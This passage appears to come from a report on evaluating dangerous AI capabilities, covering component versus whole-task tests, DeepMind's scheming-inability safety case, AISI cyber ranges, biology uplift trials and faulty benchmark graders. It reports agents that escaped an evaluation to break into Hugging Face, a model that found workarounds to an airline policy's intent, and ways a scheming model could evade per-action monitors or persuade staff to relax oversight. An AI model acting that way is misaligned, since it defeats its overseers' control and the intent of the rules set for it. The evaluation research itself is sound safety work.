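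Past cases make steps look more necessary than they are, because attackers usually take the easiest route. If finding an account has always been easy, nearly every recorded theft will include that step, and the records will be of almost no help in predicting what thieves would do if they couldn't get one. This bias matters most for the steps evaluators care about, because a model that fails a step, like a thief who can't get an account, can't use the usual route.

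The evaluators' own map has a similar problem, because people who have built tests around certain steps find it hard to imagine the harm happening without those steps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers draw their own pathways to the harm, compare them with the developer's, and work out what the differences imply. It also recommends that each reviewer make an assessment alone before the group discusses it, so that neither the developer's view nor the first speaker's limits what the others consider. The six reviewers were not fully independent in this way, since they had all read DeepMind's argument before developing their pathways, but they still found several pathways that the argument did not cover.

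If two groups map the routes independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many routes both have missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the first group lists eight routes, the second lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's routes, which suggests that it finds about half of all routes. Since it found six, there would be about 12 in total. The two lists together contain 10 different routes, so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to think of the same routes. This is likely when they have the same training, so it is better not to recruit both from the same security company.

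### Running the task with the step blocked

Searching and mapping depend on what people can think of, so evaluators can also make the step impossible and see whether anyone still reaches the goal. To block step A, they might set up the simulated network so that there is no way to get an account, and then ask an agent to get the document.

To test whether a step is unavoidable, evaluators have to block every way of completing it. Suppose an agent is asked to obtain a document from a network, and the step is getting a login. If the evaluators only strengthen the passwords, an agent that finds a login in an old file has still completed the step, and its success shows only that the block leaked. If they block too much, for example by taking the file server off the network, they may also close routes that avoid the step, and the agent's failures then don't show that the step is unavoidable. To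 help detect this, the evaluators can run the same task with the step supplied, here by giving the agent an account. If the agent obtains the document in 24 of 30 runs with an account and in none of 30 without one, the network works and the missing account explains the difference. If it also fails with an account, the blocked runs don't show whether the step is unavoidable.

If a run with the step blocked fails, there may be no other route, or the solver may have missed one. Evaluators should therefore use the best solvers available, such as stronger models, human experts and agents given a complete map of the network, and not only the model whose safety is in question. If that model really cannot do A, its ordinary end-to-end run is already a blocked run and shows little about what a better solver would find. If any solver succeeds without the step, the step is avoidable, and evaluators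 can then test whether the model in question can use the new route.

If no blocked run succeeds, testers can estimate an upper limit on the success rate with a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. With no success in 30 blocked runs, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The exact limit is the success rate p that would produce 30 failures in a row only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p = 9.5%.

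A 10% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can easily keep trying, since 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. That many runs is feasible for a short automated task, but not when each run takes a human expert a week.

The rule also assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that the runs are independent. If one agent with one prompt never looks at backups, all 30 runs will share that oversight. The rule is then still correct about that agent with that prompt, but it gives very little evidence about whether another route exists. Splitting the runs among several solvers makes them more informative about the network but weakens the limit for each solver. If three solvers each fail all ten of their runs,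 the limit on the average success rate is still about 10%, but the limit for any one solver is about 26%.

A limit on the success rate in a simulated network applies only to that network. A real company might have a forgotten test server that the simulation lacks, so applying the limit to real networks requires an argument about how they differ from the simulation.

### Running the task with only the goal

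Blocking a step tests only a possibility that the evaluators already had in mind. To find routes they did not think of, they can give agents the goal without a list of steps, hints about tools or intermediate targets, accept any route to success, and record how each success came about. Such runs need strong containment because they encourage agents to look for ways around the expected task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also started from an evaluation.

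Each success shows one route. After enough successes, most routes will be familiar, and the evaluators will want to know how likely the next success is to use a new one. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of routes that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of successes. If 50 successes include four routes seen once, the chance that the next success uses a new route is about 4/50, or 8%.

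This works if the 50 successes could have come in any order, because each was then equally likely to be last. The last one would have used a new route only if no other success used its route, which is true of four of the 50. So the last success would have used a new route 8% of the time, and the next one should be about as likely to do so.

Marcel Böhme applied this reasoning to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). A testing program feeds a piece of software thousands of random inputs and records which parts of the software each one triggers. Böhme treats the inputs as sampled animals and the parts of the software as species. Testing is unfinished if inputs keep reaching new parts of the program, just as a survey is unfinished if an ecologist keeps catching new species. The estimate is useful because testers can use it to infer something about what they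 haven't yet observed from what they have.

Component testing has to borrow these methods, and they fit it imperfectly. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the successes are independent draws from an unchanging source. If evaluators rewrite the prompt after reading the first 20 successes, they change the source. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz examined the same problem for software-testing programs that adapt to what they have found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). The estimate is also rough when few routes have been seen only once. Chance could easily have produced two such routes or seven, which would give estimates of 4% or 14%.

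The estimate also depends on what the evaluators count as a different route. If finding a password in an email and finding one in a spreadsheet count as different routes, the record will contain many routes seen only once, and the estimate will be high. If both count as "found an account", the estimate will be lower. The evaluators should decide how finely to describe routes before they look at the runs. The natural choice is the level of detail they have already used to describe what each step contributes.

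A new route may still include the step in question, so the 8% is not the chance of finding a way around it. If all 50 successes went through step A, the rule of three gives a more direct figure, an upper limit of about 6% on the share of this agent's successes that avoid A. The 6% in the previous section's calculation about failing B was instead the largest share of able agents that could manage without the step if the claim was to hold. An agent that finds accounts easily will use one nearly every time, just as thieves do in the incident records. It might avoid A in 0% of its successes and still be able to get the document without an account every time, if it had to. Evaluators need both runs that give the agent only the goal, to find routes nobody had listed, and blocked runs, to find out whether any route remains once the usual one is closed. If a run with only the goal turns up a route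 without the step, the claim that the step is unavoidable is false.

Both sets of numbers describe agents that try things more or less at random. A determined attacker who learns of a rare route will use it every time, so a route that accounts for 1% of successes in testing can account for all of them later. A low chance of discovering something new is therefore much weaker evidence of safety against an intelligent adversary than against program faults that ordinary users might trigger.

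### Two abilities that severe harm was said to need

Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would need both the stealth of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The external review closely examined the claim that both abilities are unavoidable.

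With this form of argument, the developer can reach its conclusion if the model really fails on either ability. DeepMind had test results for both, so a false failure on one would not have invalidated the argument. But the results are relevant only to the second branch, so the first needs separate support.

DeepMind's diagram of the argument gives "expert consensus" as support for the claim that a model needs awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers checked the two sources it cites. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that a model needs some awareness to deceive its overseers deliberately, but does not say how much. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues explains why awareness matters for deception, but also discusses ways in which AI systems go wrong without any. The reviewers concluded that the sources show awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety, but not that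 severe harm requires at least a basic level of it.

The claim that an AI system would need exceptional stealth has weaker support. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no examples in the paper, only a short argument that companies have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. DeepMind inferred that an AI system under similar supervision would have to be as stealthy as those few. This follows only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as employees, and AI agents resemble employees in the respects that matter for supervision. DeepMind itself had listed reasons to doubt this: AI agents may act faster than people, have more opportunities to do damage, and write more code than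 anyone can review, and companies may supervise them less to save money.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples, as the previous checks recommend. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one change made through a privileged channel got past ordinary controls and caused the damage without anyone needing to hide anything.

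These cases are imperfect evidence against DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike meets it, but Knight Capital, at under half a billion dollars, does not. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model with hostile aims. A defender of the argument could reply that a deliberately destructive change would have to look harmless to whoever approves it, which takes some stealth. This reply supports the claim that stealth helps, and perhaps that some stealth is necessary, but not that the model needs to be as stealthy as the best humans. A harmful change that resembles an ordinary mistake can get past people who regularly let ordinary mistakes through.

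The review mentions a third case, which is closer in one respect. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, deliberately concealed enormous unauthorised positions while under the bank's normal supervision. In 2008 they cost the bank about €4.9 billion, far above the threshold. He had to hide what he was doing, so the case is evidence about how much stealth is needed, not about whether any is needed.

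The reviewers' objections go beyond the level of stealth to whether either ability is needed at all. They can be set against the four possible combinations:

| The model has | DeepMind's claim | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | It might cause severe harm. | None |
| Stealth only | It cannot. | Its instructions or its data may tell it what it would otherwise have to work out about its situation. |
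| Awareness only | It cannot. | It may persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly if they support what it is doing. |
| Neither | It cannot. | An employee's mistake may give it so much access that it needs neither. |

The reviewers recommend replacing the "or" in DeepMind's second branch with "and", so that DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities. This would deal with the second and third rows, because a model that lacks both abilities cannot use a route that needs either. The two together would form a cut set, even though neither is unavoidable on its own. The change would not deal with the last row. The reviewers describe three scenarios in which an employee gives an AI agent too much access, for example in a badly isolated test environment or while using it as a coding assistant. They judge all three moderately plausible, and in each they list awareness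 and stealth as helpful but not necessary. If they are right, the conclusion would not follow even if Gemini lacked both abilities.

DeepMind can avoid part of this problem by limiting its claim. The main text of its paper is mostly about harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, but the claim at the top of the diagram is broader, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. An accident that starts with an employee's mistake counts only against the broader claim. Even under the narrower claim, though, the environment can do some of the model's work. The reviewers note that stored notes, tool outputs and background documents can gradually give a model the awareness it lacks, and that a series of individually harmless actions can get past monitors that check one action at a time. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, and the reviewers thought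 a model inside such a system might need less of either ability than the tests assumed.

The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results supported the claims, on a scale from strong confirmation through moderate and weak confirmation to disconfirmation. For both stealth and awareness, they found moderate confirmation that Gemini does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak confirmation that it lacks the ability in a form that would matter in real use, because the same failures would also be likely if the tasks covered only a narrow part of the ability or if the surrounding system made up for what the model lacked. These ratings are the judgement of a small team, and the two members who produced them found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The counterexamples matter more because others can check them.

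The reviewers held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as exploratory research. As research, the argument had the merit of premises stated clearly enough for outsiders to challenge. DeepMind explained the intent behind its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply.

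Google DeepMind's policy still relies on a claim about necessity. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, defines a critical capability level by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. A path that DeepMind did not foresee, or did not consider a main one, might require less capability. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels is acceptable to develop and deploy, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. Current releases rely on this reasoning. For example, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached none of the levels, and that the newer model has no meaningful new capabilities.

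For misalignment, the 2026 framework adds a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it can still be acceptable if DeepMind judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second judgment is about what the model would do, so it does not require showing that an ability is unavoidable. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, quotes the new level's definition, which a model meets when significant undermining of human control "cannot be ruled out". The commentary calls this vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would decide the matter. The definition does have one advantage over the 2025 argument, because it does not assume that a model must be stealthy to cause a loss of control. But somebody still has to choose tests for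 the level, and to count a model's failure on them as evidence that humans will keep control, they will have to argue that losing control requires what the tests measure.

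## What passing every step shows

If the agent in the document example passes all four component tests, the evaluators no longer know of any tested step that would stop it from obtaining the document. It may still be unable to, because an untested step, trouble combining the steps or unreliability could make it fail. But the evaluators need other evidence to claim that it can't obtain the document, such as failed attempts at the whole task.

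How likely the agent is to have the whole ability depends on how many models without it pass all the parts anyway, which the component tests can't measure. Suppose again that there are 2,000 imaginary agents, 600 able to get the document and 1,400 unable, and that 570 of the able ones pass all four tests. If 10% of the unable agents also pass, 570 of the 710 that pass are able, or 80%. If 80% of the unable agents pass, the share is only 34%, so the passes have told the evaluators almost nothing beyond the 30% they started with. A developer who needs the chance of ability to be below 5% can't claim inability in either case.

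To find out which case they are in, evaluators have to give models that do well on component tests something closer to the whole task. Researchers have done this for computer attacks and laboratory biology.

### Separate hacking tasks and whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a test system. It also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a long attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports results from both for Anthropic's model. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

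AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18.

The capture-the-flag tasks are different from the 32 steps of the range, so the 73% and 3-in-10 results don't measure the parts and the whole of one attack. A month later, AISI published a sharper comparison in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The hardest component tests in the set are six narrow tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more.

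| Model | The six longest narrow tasks | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Solved five every time, and the sixth every time without a limit on tokens | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Solved all six every time | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on the narrow tasks and allowed up to 100 million on the ranges, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the lower scores on the ranges. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6 by chance. Small differences in reliability also have a large effect over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would take about 96% reliability at each step, and finishing 6 in 10 would take about 98%. A component test with ten runs per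 step would seldom detect that difference.

Still, three successes in ten are enough to show that the model can do the whole task in that network, and an attacker can keep trying. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to other networks, because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

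By December AISI had a harder range, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents received a goal but no list of steps. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above about 78%, so reliability was no longer the obstacle for that model in that network.

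Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the network still differed from a real target. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation and disabled the models' own safeguards. A badly configured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. A test of the whole task can therefore do a step for the model by accident, as a component test does on purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

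### Written biology tests and laboratory work

In biology, the gap between results on the parts and on the whole task was wider. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but all scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

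The models also helped beginners with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written and computer tasks to 57 people without biology expertise. Some worked with AI models and others with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

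Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols or training in technique, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included useless ones.

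The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, so there was no sign of an effect. Experts and practised forecasters, who knew how well the models did on tests, had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate hindrance or a large help. The interval for written tasks begins just above that range, although the two studies measured different things. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading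 at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

The 5.2% in Hong and colleagues' study is the share of participants who passed three component tests. METR's post describes this main result as end-to-end success, but it doesn't meet this report's definition of the term. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to use what they had assembled themselves, and the researchers note that nobody joined the steps into one workflow. Presumably fewer could have carried one product through the whole sequence, and they would also have needed to set up a laboratory and buy materials.

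Participants can pass one step on a component measure without having what they need for the next. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested DNA pieces as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. In a later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By their count, 29 people began the last assembly attempt with the right pieces and method, so up to 41% of those succeeded at the bench, against 21% on the original count. They attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

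That is a reason to expect a larger effect today, but nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Scores on written tests have kept rising. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, compared with 31% for human experts. Because every model passed, a developer can't use this test to decide which of them to worry about.

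### Acting before anyone has shown the ability

Developers have nevertheless tightened safeguards because models passed component tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 measures, which include filters that block a narrow range of help with biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Its policy required these measures once a model could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the measures.

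Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold that ordinary protections were sufficient. Opus 4 had better results, so Anthropic could not say the same of it. Anthropic said it might withdraw the measures if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold.

The laboratory trial that began a month later included Opus 4, so it gives some evidence about whether this was a false alarm. The trial found no significant benefit to novices, but its interval includes a 2.6-fold benefit, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. If the alarm was wrong about Opus 4, it was probably just early, because Anthropic has since placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, its level for help with known weapons.

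OpenAI went through the same stages with GPT-6 Astra, but within a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so OpenAI couldn't leave the question until release. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

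On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI feared that material from the benchmark had got into the model's training data, so it built a new set from recent flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. These attacks are positive evidence of ability. OpenAI did not claim to have such evidence in its August announcement.

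The published examples are mostly evidence about finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI made a judgement in going from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems. AISI's December range comes closer to testing whether Astra can carry out a whole attack when given only a goal, though Astra had the head start and faced no defenders. OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so neither company had to choose between ignoring the passes and withholding the model.

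### False alarms and missed dangers

Safeguards cost roughly the same whether or not the model is dangerous. They are worth having if p × L is greater than S, where p is the chance that the model has the ability, L is the loss the safeguards would prevent on average if it does, and S is their cost. If L is 50 times S, safeguards are worth having once p is above 2%. The estimate of L has to account for how few people would try to cause the harm and for the attackers who would get past the safeguards.

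In the imaginary example, p was 30% before the tests, which would already have justified safeguards. After the model passed every step, p was at least 34%. Only failures could have lowered it enough to do without safeguards, so a developer whose model passes has the same reason for caution as before.

Nobody knows L well, but Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough guide. Forecasters in the study associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The 2025 trial makes a fivefold benefit unlikely for the models of that time, but it did not test today's models.

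The burden of a false alarm is easier to see, and it differs between fields. Anthropic's filters cover a narrow range of biology, and the company expected them to flag some legitimate requests and add moderate computing costs. Cyber safeguards affect more people, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate security work, and even some tasks unrelated to security. If L is only ten times S, the break-even chance rises to 10%, and a better estimate of p becomes worth getting.

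The conclusion "cannot rule out" also becomes less useful once every new model passes the available tests. It then applies to all of them, so it doesn't help anyone decide which model needs the strictest controls or when to relax them. The developer can reasonably apply the safeguards first, as long as it then runs a more informative test.

### The next test

That test should cover the link between steps, which the component tests leave out. A simple version feeds the agent's own result from one step into the next. In the document example, the test of B would start with whatever account the agent found in A, not the one the evaluators chose. The notebook check in the laboratory trial was similar, since it looked at which DNA people took to the bench instead of which DNA they had requested.

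If the agent gets through the joins between steps, evaluators should run the whole task from the start, in conditions as close to the real ones as safety allows. For computer attacks, that now means starting outside the network and using a range with defenders who respond. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of its December range and to test models from both outside and inside, which would measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to move around afterwards.

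For biology, it means a threat simulation with a safe virus, current models and more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77. Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and most of that was fixed, so testing more than one model in the same trial would add little to the cost.

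Trials like this take longer than the days or weeks that companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post proposes running them about twice a year, using them to check how reliable the quick tests are, and building the safeguards in the meantime. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back, so it has to run the whole-task test before release.

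## Checking a failure before relying on it

When the agent in the document example fails the test of B, the evaluators learn about its ability only if the failure is real. A failure is false if the model has the ability tested. Some false failures come from the test and others from the model. The score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, evaluators need the full record of each run: what the agent wrote, what its tools returned, how much of its budget it used, and the state of the network at the end.

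In guidelines from 2024, METR, formerly ARC Evals, sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability, and its fix would work on almost any task. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. In between are tradeoffs, where a fix would help on this task but might cause problems on others. METR asks evaluators to correct for spurious failures even during the final test. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

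A failure may be spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. The guidelines also warn researchers not to lower a score through their choice of which runs to exclude or repeat. This matters because a developer who hopes to claim that a model lacks a capability benefits from low scores. The group called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet followed them in a full evaluation.

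### Tasks that nobody could pass

The task itself is the easiest thing to check first, since that doesn't involve the model. If a task is broken, many runs usually stop at the same place with an error the agent did not cause, or every model fails, including models that do well on similar tasks. To confirm that the task works, someone can carry out a known solution in the agent's environment, with the agent's tools, and see whether the grader accepts it. That person should use only the information the agent receives. ARC Evals notes that human testers sometimes rely on a helpful detail the agent can't see.

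Some faults come and go, so one successful run of the known solution does not rule them out. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the model, mentions in a footnote that the company had reduced failures in the computers hosting a test. Two competing models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, then scored higher than their own developers had reported.

### Correct solutions that the grader rejects

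If the known solution passes, the grader accepts at least one correct solution, but it may reject others. Component tests are especially prone to this fault because the same people often write the grader and draw the map of routes, so a solution they did not think of is likely to be missing from both.

The best-documented case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The model sees a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024, partly for use under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the older SWE-bench rejected correct solutions, so three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500.

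The review missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed.
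- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the fault described and failed on the other two.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole set, but it is the right figure for interpreting a failure. Faulty tests cause failures, so they are more common among failed tasks than in the full set, and an inability claim rests on the failed tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the models' apparent inability may therefore have come from faulty tests.

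Some models solved problems that the tests made nearly impossible, including 31 that OpenAI counted for GPT-5.2. In one of them, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned when the software's developers had added an option that the hidden tests required but the description did not. It had evidently seen information about the fix in training. A strong model's pass therefore doesn't prove that the grader is fair to a model that hasn't seen the same information.

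OpenAI recommended switching to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can copy this method with little work, since they usually have far fewer than 731 tasks.

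A second case shows that whether a solution counts as a failure may be a matter of opinion. τ2-bench tests models as customer service agents. In one task, a customer wants to change a flight booked in basic economy. The airline's rules forbid changes to such bookings, so the expected response is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead offered to upgrade the customer first and then move the flight, because the rules let any customer change cabin and let customers in higher cabins change flights. The customer would have paid more but got what he needed, and the grader marked the solution as a failure. Anthropic called it "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it had failed because it was unanticipated.

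The system card that Anthropic published for the same model is less enthusiastic. It describes the detour as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent, and reports a similar trick in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. Anthropic submitted corrections to the benchmark's creators and reported scores for both versions:

| Model | Airline tasks, original | Airline tasks, corrected |
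|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The corrections also fixed other faults, so the detours explain only part of the difference. But Opus 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and scored ten points higher on the corrected ones. A grader that accepts only one answer can lower the most capable model's score the most, because that model is the most likely to find another.

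Whether the grade was wrong depends on what the task was supposed to measure. If it was whether the model could get the customer onto another flight, the grade was wrong. If it was whether the model could follow the airline's policy, the grade is defensible, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to follow the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the airline wanted to prevent every way of changing such a booking, the model stopped looking for workarounds.

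### What the test was supposed to measure

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that this question comes before any score. They regard a score as an inference about ability, though it is usually presented as a measurement. The inference depends on a theory of what it means to be able to do the task, and most evaluators never state their theory.

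The usual unstated theory is that a score equals true ability plus random error. If that were right, repeating the test would average the error away. Jo and Wilson object that AI models also make systematic errors, and they write a more realistic version as

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Repeating a test 20 times with the same wording, settings and context reduces only the last term. If the prompt misleads the agent about its tools, or the grader rejects its solution, the same thing will happen in every run.

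One family of statistical models from educational testing comes close to the logic of component tests. These models give each task a slip probability, the chance that someone with all the required skills fails anyway (a false failure), and a guess probability, the chance that someone without them passes. The evaluator also has to decide whether a task requires every skill on its list or any one of them, like an AND node or an OR node in an attack tree. The airline grader allowed for only one way to succeed, although the rules contained at least two.

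Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight language tasks and analysed the same answers under four theories. The two theories that give a single score ranked the models mostly similarly, but conclusions about particular skills could differ a lot. Under a theory with a short list of skills, poor results in recommending films counted against a model's social reasoning. Under another that added world knowledge to the list, the estimate for social reasoning was much higher, because the poor results could be due to missing knowledge. An evaluator makes the same kind of attribution when concluding from a failed test of B that the agent can't raise permissions, since the agent might instead have been unable to use the command line.

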